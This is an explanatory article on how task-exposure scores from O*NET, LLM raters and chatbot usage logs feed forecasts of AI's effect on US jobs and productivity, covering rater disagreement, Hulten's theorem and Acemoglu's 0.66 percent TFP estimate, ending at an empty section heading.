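# How official forecasts use task exposure to predict AI's effect on growth and jobs, and what they leave out

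## What a task-exposure forecast is

A task-exposure forecast is an estimate, based on the tasks people do at work, of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth or jobs. The forecaster splits each occupation into tasks, judges which of them AI could do or speed up, and uses those judgements to estimate, for example, how many tenths of a percentage point AI will add to annual growth or how many million workers' jobs it may change. Economists have produced many such forecasts since 2023, when it became clear that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do a good deal of office work.

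Governments want to estimate AI's effect on growth and jobs because tax revenue and the weight of public debt depend on how fast the economy grows, and training programmes depend on which jobs are likely to change. In the United States, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes a baseline projection, a single central path for the economy and the federal budget against which Congress can measure the cost of a new law. In February, CBO (2026) projected that path for ten years, assuming that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. It included faster productivity growth as more firms adopt generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. A month earlier, CBO (2026) had put growth in real GDP (the economy's output after removing price changes) at 1.8 percent a year for 2027 and 2028, and explained that it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. A few tenths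 of a percentage point from AI is large relative to that rate, so a baseline needs an estimate of AI's effect, and a task-exposure calculation is one way to get it.

### From a list of tasks to a number

The calculation begins with a list of occupations and their tasks. An occupation is a category of jobs whose holders do broadly the same work, and a task is one unit of work within a job, such as checking time sheets. For the United States, the list usually comes from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free public database that the Labor Department sponsors. O*NET has profiles of over 900 occupations and more than 19,000 task statements, along with the abilities, skills and activities that each occupation requires.

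O*NET's *Payroll and Timekeeping Clerks* profile lists 21 tasks. Payroll clerks compute wages and deductions, look for discrepancies in time sheets, file payroll tax returns and answer employees' questions about pay. They also coordinate charity campaigns that take donations out of wages. To make the forecaster's method easier to follow, suppose a clerk has only ten tasks and spends an hour on each.

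The forecaster then scores each task for exposure, which means asking whether AI could do it or speed it up. The answer depends on the test. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built around one, could cut the time it takes by at least half with no loss of quality. A rater using that test might count five of the clerk's tasks as exposed (computing wages, checking time sheets, recording transfers and resignations, tracking leave, compiling reports) and five others as not exposed, including collecting timecards and training staff to use the timekeeping system. The occupation's exposure score is the share of its work that counts as exposed, which for this clerk is one half.

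How much that half matters to the whole economy depends on how much payroll work there is, so the forecaster weights each occupation, typically by employment for jobs forecasts and by wages for growth forecasts. The United States had 161,100 payroll and timekeeping clerks in 2024, with median pay of $55,290, or roughly $8.9 billion combined. That is under three hundredths of one percent of an economy of about $32 trillion, the size that CBO's budget figures imply. Automating all payroll work would barely move GDP, so a forecast adds up the effects across hundreds of occupations to reach its total.

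Exposure describes what AI could do, but many employers will not use it, or will use it for less than they could. Forecasters correct for this with an adoption rate, which can mean either the share of firms or workers using AI at all or the share of exposable work they do with it. If the clerk's employer has bought an AI tool and the clerk uses it for two of the five exposed tasks, a survey of firms would count the employer as an adopter, but only 40 percent of the exposable work is done with AI. A growth forecast needs the share of work. Lee (2026), in *Position*, lists factors that can keep that share low: cost, missing data, rules, managers' beliefs, workers' reluctance, and AI output that falls short of what the next step in the process requires.

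The next step is to estimate the cost saving, the fall in the cost of a task when a worker uses AI for it. This tends to be smaller than the exposure test suggests, because the employer has to pay for the tool and somebody has to check its output. Eloundou and colleagues guessed that real time savings would fall short of their own ratings. Suppose AI cuts the cost of each of the clerk's two AI-assisted tasks by a quarter. That is worth half an hour in ten, so although half the job is exposed and a fifth of it is done with AI, its cost falls by only 5 percent. These figures are invented, but every forecast of this type shrinks in the same way at each step, and the result depends as much on the later steps as on the exposure scores, which get most of the attention.

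A growth forecast usually ends with an estimate of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official figures, distinguishes TFP from labour productivity, or output per hour worked. If AI lets a payroll clerk finish the same work in fewer hours, labour productivity rises even when the employer spends as much on AI as it saves on wages. TFP does not rise in that case, because it counts the software and computers as inputs too. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, is one forecast of TFP. It uses the framework of the economist Daron Acemoglu, whose 2024 estimate is the model for much of this work, and calculates the gain in TFP from the share of economic activity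 that AI affects and the cost savings from adopting it.

A jobs estimate often involves far fewer steps than a growth forecast. The forecaster picks a threshold, counts the workers in occupations at or above it and reports the total. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, estimated that about 19 percent of US workers may see at least half of their tasks affected. Such a count would include all payroll clerks, who are at exactly half, but would include none of them if the rater had judged one more of their tasks unexposed. The count doesn't account for adoption rates or cost savings. The same scores can therefore produce an alarming number for jobs and a modest one for growth without the two conflicting, because only the growth number is scaled down by those factors.

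### Where the method came from

Economists used to describe jobs mainly by the education of the people who held them. By the 1990s they had good evidence that industries that bought more computers also employed more college graduates, and they called this skill-biased technical change. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) objected that this term labelled the correlation without explaining what computers do that makes graduates more valuable.

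Autor and colleagues proposed looking at work from a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks, and asking which of them a computer could perform. They concluded that computers could perform routine tasks, meaning those a machine can accomplish by following explicit rules. Adding up a payroll is routine in this sense, but persuading a manager to approve overtime is not, because nobody can write down the rules for doing it. They tested the idea by joining the Labor Department's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the forerunner of O*NET, to census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s on, labour shifted from routine tasks to nonroutine analytic and interactive ones, with the shift concentrated in the industries that were computerising fastest. The shift also appeared at every level of education, which is evidence against the view that better schooling was driving it.

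The change of approach depended on distinguishing tasks from skills. *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market* (Autor and Price, 2013) defines a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, and a skill as something a worker has. A machine can take over a task without having the worker's skills. Autor and colleagues pointed out that cash machines took on many of the bank teller's functions, although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

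*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) later extended the task model into a theory of employment as a whole. In their account, automation displaces workers from tasks they used to do, while the creation of new tasks reinstates workers and raises the demand for labour. They attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Exposure scores rate only tasks that already exist, so they leave out the new ones.

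Researchers were scoring occupations before 2023. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne labelled some US occupations for automation potential and used a machine-learning classifier to estimate the rest. By 2023, the distinction between routine and nonroutine work was no longer a good guide to what a machine could do, because language models learn from examples and don't need a programmer to spell out the rules. Several teams published new scores that year, and those of Eloundou and colleagues became the most widely used. In *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) call them a central empirical input to the debate over the future of work, and criticize policy analysts for still using them without the original cautions or other researchers' later improvements.

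### What exposure does not tell you

The most important of those cautions is that a "highly exposed" job is not necessarily at risk. BLS sorts US occupations into four groups by their relative exposure. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, a category is not a forecast of employment, wages or productivity, nor an estimate of how likely employers are to adopt AI or to replace workers with it. An occupation in the "low" group is not necessarily safe either.

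The payroll clerk shows why these outcomes come apart.

- **Job loss.** An office with twenty such clerks saves the equivalent of one clerk's pay. The employer might cut a post, or keep all twenty and clear a backlog of tax queries, or take on payroll work for other firms and hire.
- **Wages.** CRS's *The Impact of Generative AI on Labor Markets* (2026), a briefing from Congress's research service, explains that technology can lower pay when it replaces the tasks that demanded the most expertise in a job, and can raise pay when it replaces those that demanded the least. Two clerks with identical scores of one half could see their wages move in opposite directions.
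- **Productivity.** If checking the AI's figures takes as long as producing them did, the exposed tasks yield no gain at all.

Bank tellers are the standard historical example. The spread of cash machines in the 1970s and 1980s went along with more bank branches and more tellers, whose work moved from handing out cash to explaining financial services. CRS notes that teller employment later fell as banking moved online, which people who tell this story often leave out. Tellers would have had a high exposure score in 1975, but that score by itself would not have predicted the rise in their employment or the later fall.

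### Three assumptions

To turn today's task list into a figure for the economy ten years from now, a forecaster has to assume that some things stay constant. Three of these assumptions matter most.

The method assumes that the list of tasks is fixed and that speeding up one task neither delays nor helps another. A clerk who starts the forecast with ten tasks ends it with the same ten, which only cost less to do. O*NET staff update the database every quarter and keep a file of emerging tasks, but an exposure score still reflects the edition used to make it. Autor and colleagues, whose paper founded the approach, found that almost half of the effect they attributed to computers came from changes in the tasks done within occupations whose names had stayed the same. Their finding is some of the best evidence against treating the list as permanent.

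A task-exposure forecast also holds AI's abilities fixed at the level the raters assessed. The clerk's five exposed tasks remain five, even if newer systems can do some of the other half of the job. BLS uses three sets of ratings of what AI could do, all describing abilities available no later than mid-2023. Judgements like these can become outdated. In 2003, Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque as examples of work that no one could reduce to programmable rules. Their judgement was sound for the computers of the time, but machines now do both.

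Finally, forecasters assume that adoption is gradual. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains the reasoning behind the official ten-year job projections, which assume that technology will progress much as it has in the past. BLS considers this assumption generally strong, partly because employers and workers need time to fit new tools into the way they work, though it concedes that AI may speed things up. CRS gives reasons for and against expecting gradual adoption. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to build new plants around them, but much of the work that AI may change already happens on computers. Payroll is a good example, though 91 percent of the payroll clerks who answered O*NET's survey called being exact or accurate "extremely important", so employers may be slow to hand the work over to AI.

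## How tasks are scored for exposure to AI

Every later step in a task-exposure forecast depends on the exposure scores, which most forecasters take from existing research. Some researchers ask people or a language model to rate each task's exposure. Others compare job descriptions with patents, or count what people already ask chatbots to do. An occupation can look highly exposed under one method and barely exposed under another, and its scores can differ as much within one method when a different model rates the tasks.

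### The time-saving test

Eloundou and colleagues wrote a rubric, a set of instructions for raters, that turns exposure into a question about time. The rater pictures a worker who has a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT in early 2023, which accepts up to 2,000 words of text and knows nothing about recent events. For each task the rater asks:

1. Could the worker finish the task in half the time or less by using the model through an ordinary chat window, with work of equal quality? If so, the task is directly exposed.
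2. If not, could the worker do it with software that somebody might build on top of the model, for example to look up information or process images? If so, the task is exposed with software.
3. If the answer to both questions is no, the task is not exposed.

"Equal quality" means that whoever receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that a model had helped. A task counts as unexposed if the model saves time but makes the work worse. The second question takes more guesswork than the first, because the software may not exist yet.

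"GPTs are GPTs" describes its 50 percent threshold as somewhat arbitrary, chosen partly because raters found it easy to apply. In the paper's trial ratings, halving the time usually meant that the model could do the core of a task or nearly all of it. With a single cut-off, a task that AI speeds up by 40 percent scores zero, the same as one it cannot help with at all.

Humans and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both applied the rubric, but they rated slightly different things. The human raters were Eloundou and colleagues, who handled activities that clearly needed physical work, and contractors with experience of reviewing OpenAI's models. They mostly rated O*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader than tasks and can belong to several occupations, and they usually did not know which occupation they were rating. For example, "Execute sales or other financial transactions"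 covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques in person and an online merchant who e-mails order confirmations, and a language model is far more useful to the merchant. GPT-4 rated all 19,265 tasks together with their occupations. Eloundou and colleagues treated the human ratings as their main results, but much of the later research uses GPT-4's.

### From ratings to an occupation's score

Eloundou and colleagues score an occupation by taking the share of its tasks that are directly exposed, plus a fraction of the share that are exposed only with software. The fraction is zero for the score called alpha, one half for beta and one for zeta.

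Suppose the rater finds four of the payroll clerk's ten one-hour tasks directly exposed, such as checking time sheets and compiling reports. Two more, tracking leave and collecting timecards, are exposed only with software that connects the model to the employer's records. The other four are not exposed. The clerk then scores 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, depending on whether the two software tasks count as zero, half or full. The human ratings show that this choice matters far more for the whole economy than for this clerk.

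| Score | Weight on tasks that need software | Payroll clerk | Average US occupation | Workers with about half or more of their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 0 | 0.4 | 0.14 | 3% |
| Beta | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 19% |
| Zeta | 1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 49% |

The widely quoted 19 percent comes from the middle row. The authors chose a weight of one half because tasks that need new software also need extra investment, but they had no measurement to support that number. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue that no data could determine the weight, because it expresses how much credit to give to a speed-up that nobody can yet achieve. Their own newer index put fewer workers in the exposed group than the 2023 scores did when the weight was one half, but more when it was zero.

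A second set of weights determines how much each task counts within an occupation. Eloundou and colleagues give tasks that O*NET labels "core" twice the weight of those it labels "supplemental". If two of the clerk's unexposed tasks are supplemental, this weighting alone raises the beta score from 0.50 to 0.56. The weights don't reflect how long a task takes or how much it matters compared with others in its group, which may be why barbers scored reasonably high on exposure. When Eloundou and colleagues used O*NET's importance ratings instead, their overall results did not change significantly, so the choice of weights probably matters more for individual occupations than for national totals.

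### Abilities and patents

In 2021, Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published a different kind of score, the AI Occupational Exposure index. They had a crowd of raters judge how closely each of about ten AI applications, such as language modelling, related to the human abilities listed in O*NET. An occupation scores high if it relies heavily on abilities that the raters linked to AI. The raters did not judge whether AI could do particular tasks, and the index uses no time threshold. The index can rank payroll clerks against plumbers, but it does not measure what share of either job AI could speed up, which a growth forecast needs.

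The economist Michael Webb compared the text of AI patents with the text of job tasks, and gave high scores to occupations whose tasks resemble what inventors have patented. This method avoids relying on anyone's opinion of what AI can do, but the scores depend on what companies choose to patent, and a patented invention may not work or be sold.

### Scores from records of use

Since 2025, AI companies have used their own records to score occupations. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) describes a measure called observed exposure, which Anthropic builds from conversations with its model Claude and from requests that businesses send to Claude through their own software. A task counts only if its beta rating is at least one half and the records contain enough work-related use of Claude for that task, about 100 observations according to Mouchel and colleagues. A task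 that counts gets full weight if people hand it over to Claude entirely and half weight if they use Claude as a helper. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by Claude's estimate of the time each one takes.

If people use Claude enough for two of the payroll clerk's ten tasks, handing over the reports completely and getting help with the time sheets, the reports count in full and the time sheets count half. The observed score is then 0.15, against a beta score of 0.5. Gaps of this size are normal. In computing and mathematical occupations, beta implies that AI could help with 94 percent of the work, while the observed score is 33 percent. Computer programmers have the highest observed score, at 75 percent, and about 30 percent of US workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have a score of zero. AI may still be able to do work with a low score. For example, Eloundou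 and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, and Massenkoff and McCrory think that rating was correct, but they have not seen Claude do the task.

The first test makes the observed score depend on the 2023 ratings. If Eloundou and colleagues rated a task as unexposed, its observed score cannot be positive, however much use is recorded. The test excludes only 3 percent of Claude's use, but it means that Anthropic's measure is not a fully independent check on the 2023 ratings.

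Microsoft's measure avoids that problem because it doesn't use the 2023 ratings. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analysed 200,000 US conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. A language model matched what the user was trying to do, and separately what the AI did, to O*NET's 332 "intermediate" work activities, which apply across occupations. In 40 percent of conversations, the two had no activity in common. For example, a user may be trying to fix a printer while the AI is doing something closer to teaching.

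An activity counts towards an occupation's score if it makes up at least 0.05 percent of Copilot use. For each activity, Tomlinson and colleagues multiply the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task by the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity, and by the activity's importance to the occupation. If Copilot completes the task in 80 percent of an activity's conversations, can handle at least a moderate part of the activity in 50 percent, and the activity makes up a fifth of the job, the activity adds 0.08 to the score. They add up the results for all activities, then average the totals for the user's side and the AI's side.

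Tomlinson and colleagues chose the 0.05 percent cut-off to spread occupations out, leaving as few as possible with all or none of their activities covered. As a result, the size of a score has little meaning on its own, and they advise using the scores only to compare occupations. The matching is also imprecise. Agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa (1 is perfect), was 0.51 between two people labelling the same conversations and 0.40 between people and the model. Even so, the occupation scores had a correlation of 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Because the two teams used different methods and data, this is fairly good evidence that the 2023 raters picked out the right kind of work.

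### How much the raters agree

Eloundou and colleagues reported that people and GPT-4 agreed on 81 percent of tasks when judging whether a task is directly exposed. But each rated only about one task in seven as directly exposed, so they would have agreed about 75 percent of the time even by choosing at random at that rate, because both would have left most tasks out. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.22. The published figures imply that GPT-4 picked out only about a third of the tasks that people considered directly exposed.

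When tasks that need software count as exposed too, agreement is 82 percent, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance, and the correlation rises to 0.65. The raters agreed reasonably well on whether AI could help with a task at all, but poorly on whether it could do so without further software. The share of workers counted as highly exposed is 3 percent or 49 percent depending on the weight given to software tasks, so it depends on a distinction that the raters could not draw reliably. GPT-4's answers also varied with the wording of the rubric. Its answers on direct exposure under two slightly different versions had a correlation of 0.61. People and GPT-4 often disagreed about meetings and negotiations, tasks where rules or customs call for human judgement, and tasks that older software could already do.

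Most of these errors shrink when a researcher averages a few dozen tasks into an occupation, provided that raters are as likely to be too generous as too strict. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) show in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* that raters do not meet this condition. They gave ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the same rubric and task descriptions. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 between the lowest and highest model, and the models' labels matched for as few as 57 percent of tasks. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, a Northwestern University article about the study, gives the range as 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks. The share of occupations rated highly exposed was 3 percent with one model and 51 percent with another.

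Some occupations' exposure scores vary widely depending on which model rates them. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, economists were 10 percent exposed in GPT-4's ratings, just over 50 percent in GPT-5's and 80 percent in Claude's. Part of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may be justified, because newer models can do more and were trained on text about what they can do. But age cannot explain most of the gap between Gemini and Claude, which are similarly recent. Claude rated chief executives and factory supervisors as highly exposed, while Gemini gave them very low scores, so the two seem to have interpreted the question differently. Lund and colleagues add that ratings differed most for supervisory jobs and jobs that mix mental and physical work.

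These differences can change a study's conclusion. Yin and colleagues used each set of scores with the same employment data to estimate how AI exposure had affected employment across US counties. With one set they found a statistically significant fall, and with another a rise too small to distinguish from zero.

Other researchers have found more agreement, at least about how occupations rank. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models rate 1,100 combinations of a task and an occupational group, then weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each task was in their own jobs. Any two models put the jobs in a similar order, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92. But the scores themselves differed widely, and the share of British jobs above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending on the model. Asking the same model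 again changed the ratings little, but switching to another version from the same company changed them as much as switching to another company's model.

Yin has said that the rankings in her study barely correlate, which is hard to reconcile with the consistency Henseke and colleagues found. The studies' designs may explain the difference. Yin and colleagues had the models put each narrow O*NET task into one class, as in the original rubric. Henseke and colleagues used broad tasks and let the models spread their answer over several classes, which reduces the effect of borderline cases. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) also found models fairly consistent. It had models rate tasks on features such as how much training data exists and how much unwritten know-how the work needs, rather than on time savings. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.72 with those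 of Eloundou and colleagues, and the more advanced models' scores had correlations above 0.8 with one another.

The scores seem usable for ranking occupations but not for measuring their level of exposure. A researcher can probably trust them to show whether payroll clerks are more exposed than electricians. But counts of workers above a threshold and growth forecasts both depend entirely on the level, and a 3.6-fold difference in exposure directly changes a growth forecast.

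### What the scores have in common

How closely exposure indices agree depends on which ones are compared. Lund and colleagues summarise work by Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro (2025), who compared a decade of exposure scores and found them weakly and sometimes negatively correlated. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the set includes Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates, which concern the computerisation of work in general. The two most cited recent indices agree closely. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, puts the correlation between Felten's index and the GPT-4 scores of Eloundou and colleagues at 0.83. Webb's patent score agrees less with Felten's index. Schaal reports a correlation of 0.31 between the two, and Rai (2026), in *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?*, finds 0.03.

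Rai suspects that Felten's index and the GPT-4 scores agree because both measure something other than AI exposure. Across 773 occupations, Felten's index has a correlation of 0.85 with a measure of how much mental ability a job requires and of minus 0.91 with a measure of manual ability. For the GPT-4 scores, the correlations are 0.70 and minus 0.83. Felten and colleagues listed the applications of AI separately, but a single factor accounts for about 88 percent of their variation. Both scores are higher for better-paid jobs, but among jobs that need similar mental ability, they are lower for the better-paid ones. Webb's score has almost no relation to mental ability and passes this test, though Rai cautions that nobody has shown that it measures AI exposure either.

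The two indices aren't wrong to score office jobs higher than roofing, because language models work with words and figures. But office jobs also differ from roofing in many other ways. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, the more exposed occupations had less dull, dirty and dangerous work. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of 750 million Chinese job advertisements, exposure had a correlation of 0.54 with whether people can do the job from home. If hiring falls in exposed occupations, the scores alone cannot show whether the cause was AI or something else that affected office work in the same years. This is a serious problem for studies of past employment, but it matters less for a forecast, which assumes an effect of AI and does not try to detect one.

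### Whose conversations are in the logs

An AI company's usage records provide evidence of what people do with AI, rather than opinions about it, but they cover only people who use that company's product. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares the occupations represented in AI conversations with the US workforce. Computing and mathematical work makes up 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude and 52 percent of business traffic, but 3.4 percent of employment. Food preparation makes up 0.7 percent of conversations and 8.8 percent of employment.

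Yin and Ogut built ten versions of the exposure score from different releases of Claude and Copilot data and ran the same employment analysis with each. Scores from Claude's consumer conversations implied that exposure had reduced employment, while scores from its business traffic gave a small positive estimate that was not statistically significant. The company, the models and the method of matching conversations to tasks were the same, so the mix of users is the most likely cause of the difference. The scores also shift over time, with 42 percent of occupations moving to a different quarter of the exposure ranking between the first and fifth releases of Anthropic's data, fourteen months apart.

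The proposed correction is to divide each occupation's score by its over-representation, meaning its share of conversations divided by its share of employment. This reduced the estimated effect on employment by 93 percent for the Anthropic measure and by 42 percent for Copilot, whose users more closely resemble the workforce as a whole. Statistical assistants fell 340 places in the ranking, and customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers rose to the top.

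The correction probably goes too far. Programmers use Claude a great deal partly because Claude is good at programming, and dividing by over-representation removes that information along with the bias. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that, after the correction, a score made only of conversation shares would just rank occupations by size. They treat the corrected and uncorrected estimates as the ends of a range, which is more defensible than choosing either.

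Software also makes errors when it matches conversations to tasks. Yin and Ogut cite work by Alexander Bick and colleagues (2026), who compared chat records with a survey that asked workers how they use AI. More than 15 percent of chats with OpenAI's models are matched to the task "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations that include it. When a payroll clerk uses AI to edit a memo, the chat therefore raises the score for editors instead of payroll clerks. The correlation between the chat-based and survey-based measures is below 0.4. Chat records also leave out workers who have already lost their jobs to AI, so they are better at measuring how AI helps workers than how it replaces them.

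### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to use more than one rater. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, fourteen models rated the same tasks and requirements from job advertisements. A single model's exposure ratings had a reliability of 0.81, on a scale where 1 means that raters are interchangeable, and averaging all fourteen models' ratings raised it to at least 0.95. Henseke and colleagues saw a similar rise, from 0.75 to 0.96, with nine models. Averaging reduces errors specific to one model, but not errors that all the models share, such as misreading the same vague task description. It also hides how much the models disagreed, so Yin and colleagues recommend publishing each model's results separately. Henseke and colleagues do this and widen the margin of error to reflect the disagreement.

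Frank and colleagues found that a weighted mix of established exposure scores predicted the risk of unemployment much better than any single score did. BLS combines five indices in its exposure categories. Combining indices reduces the dependence on one definition of exposure, but the result no longer has a plain meaning such as "share of tasks that AI could do in half the time".

Another proposal is to have models rate tasks from evidence, because their ratings from memory are unstable. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found that changing only the setting that controls a model's randomness changed more than 20 percent of the labels. That share fell below 1.6 percent when they gave the models news reports and research abstracts relevant to each task, facts about the workplace, and instructions to reason step by step.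 Where the two methods disagreed, human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label in over 72 percent of cases.

Evidence should help a model rate tasks when its idea of what AI can do is outdated or exaggerated. Readers can also check the reasons for a label, which they couldn't do with GPT-4's original ratings. It is harder to establish that the labels are more accurate, because stable answers can be wrong and news coverage of AI leans towards success stories. Mouchel and colleagues point out that their new scores are closer to Claude's recorded use, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate, since a measure of what AI could do should be higher than a measure of what people already use it for.

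For *Who Counts as Exposed?*, the same team turned this method into an index. Seven models with freely downloadable weights rated all 18,796 combinations of occupation and task in O*NET, and the team stored every answer. Other researchers can repeat these ratings, unlike the 2023 scores from an early version of GPT-4, and can run them again as AI improves. The index also weights tasks by how often workers told O*NET they do them, so an annual task no longer counts as much as a daily one.

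The team released the index with and without an adjustment that fits the ratings to Claude's usage records. The adjustment brings back the bias towards Claude's users and shifts exposure towards better-paid jobs. How much the software tasks should count is unclear in both versions, so Mouchel and colleagues recalculated their headline results for every weight from zero to one.

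## How exposure scores become a growth forecast

Most task-exposure forecasts of growth multiply the estimated share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the estimated percentage by which AI will lower the cost of that work. The result is the estimated gain in TFP. If AI affects a tenth of all work and makes it 20 percent cheaper, TFP rises by 2 percent. Forecasters justify this calculation with a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. They mostly accept the theorem but disagree about the numbers to put into it.

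### Hulten's theorem

Payroll work illustrates the theorem. American employers pay their payroll clerks about $8.9 billion a year. If AI cut the cost of that work by 10 percent, employers would save $890 million, and the people and equipment behind that spending could produce something else. In a competitive market, their pay roughly matches the value of what they could produce elsewhere, so the economy gains about $890 million of other output with no more labour or capital. That gain, about 0.003 percent of GDP, equals payroll clerks' pay as a share of GDP multiplied by the 10 percent cost saving.

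The same reasoning applies to every task, so the forecaster can add them up:

TFP gain = (task 1's share of GDP × its cost saving) + (task 2's share × its cost saving) + ...

With a single average saving for all affected tasks, this shortens to:

TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving

The formula leaves out knock-on effects, such as clerks changing jobs and payroll services getting cheaper. Hulten showed that these hardly matter if the change is small and the economy is already efficient. In an efficient economy, people and machines already work where they are worth most, so moving a few of them adds almost nothing to total output. The forecaster also doesn't need to know whether AI replaces the clerk or helps the clerk work faster, because the formula uses only the cost saving.

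### Why it works only for small changes

*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) stresses that Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation, so it becomes less accurate as the productivity change gets larger. The formula treats a task's share of the economy as fixed, but the share usually shrinks as the task gets cheaper.

Suppose a payroll clerk spends one hour in ten on time sheets and AI cannot speed up the other nine. If AI makes the clerk 10 percent faster at time sheets, total output rises by 0.9 percent, close to the 1 percent given by multiplying the task's share of working time by the speed-up. If the clerk becomes ten times as fast, output rises by 9.9 percent, but multiplying gives 90 percent. Even if time sheets took no time, output could rise by only 11 percent, because the other nine hours remain.

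The error is much smaller if the forecaster multiplies by the cost saving instead of the speed-up. A clerk who is ten times as fast saves 90 percent of the time, and a tenth of 90 percent is 9 percent, which is close to the true figure. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) puts a productivity boost of about 175 percent into the formula and gets a gain of 20 percent over ten years. But a worker with that boost produces 2.75 times as much per hour, which saves 64 percent of the time, and with that figure the same calculation gives about 7 percent.

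Baqaee and Farhi also show that two industries of equal size can affect the economy very differently. Walmart and electricity production each have sales of about 4 percent of US GDP, so they get the same weight under Hulten's theorem, but losing much of the electricity supply would do far more damage because other industries cannot easily do without it. Accounting for this raised their estimate of the world output lost to the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23 to 0.61 percent.

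The effect is reversed for improvements. If buyers don't want much more of a product as it gets cheaper, the industry that makes it shrinks as a share of the economy, and its further progress adds less to overall growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, or growth disease, after William Baumol. *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2025) gives the example of US computer and electronics manufacturing, where TFP rose by around 800 percent from 1995 to 2007 while the industry's share of the economy fell from 2.2 to 1.7 percent. According to Baqaee and Farhi, effects of this kind took 20 percentage points off US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014.

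### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known use of the formula for AI is Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), published in *Economic Policy* in 2025. It uses four inputs to estimate how much AI would raise US TFP over ten years.

Acemoglu used a set of ratings from Eloundou and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged how much of each task AI could do, on a five-step scale. These are separate from the time-saving ratings behind the alpha, beta and zeta scores. He counted a task as exposed only if its score was above one half, which left 4,089 tasks. After weighting occupations by their total wages, he found that exposed tasks made up 20 percent of the US wage bill, and he assumed that their share of GDP was the same.

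Acemoglu assumed that 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth doing with AI. The figure comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision, the AI that interprets images. They compared the cost of a vision system with the cost of the workers it could replace, and found that the system would save money in only 23 percent of the tasks. Most exposed tasks involve text rather than images, and Acemoglu acknowledged that applying the figure to all of them was "not an innocuous step", but he had no equivalent estimate for other kinds of AI.

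Acemoglu puts the labour cost saving at 27 percent, the average of two experiments. In Noy and Zhang (2023), white-collar workers who used ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2023), customer service agents with an AI assistant resolved problems about 14 percent faster. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, by Peng and colleagues (2023), in which programmers using AI were 55.8 percent faster, because the task was narrow and the AI had trained extensively on similar code. The two results he averaged are so far apart that 27 percent is a rough guide to what AI would save in hundreds of other occupations.

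Besides labour, employers pay for offices, computers and other capital, so a 27 percent saving on labour is a smaller saving overall. Acemoglu multiplied the 27 percent by labour's share of costs, 53.5 percent, and got 14.4 percent.

AI therefore affects 4.6 percent of GDP (20 percent × 23 percent) and makes that work 14.4 percent cheaper, which raises TFP by 0.66 percent. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.06 percentage points a year, far below the 1.8 percent annual GDP growth that CBO projects. Changes this small are well within the range where Hulten's theorem works. A cost saving of 14.4 percent is the same as a productivity gain of 16.8 percent, and using 16.8 percent in the formula gives a TFP gain of 0.77 percent.

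An April 2024 draft put the gain at 0.71 percent, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The published version, Acemoglu (2025), keeps the revised figure of 0.66 percent. The revision seems to come from labour's share of costs. Economists who worked from the draft cite a share of 57 percent, which gives 0.71 in the formula.

### Tasks that are hard to learn

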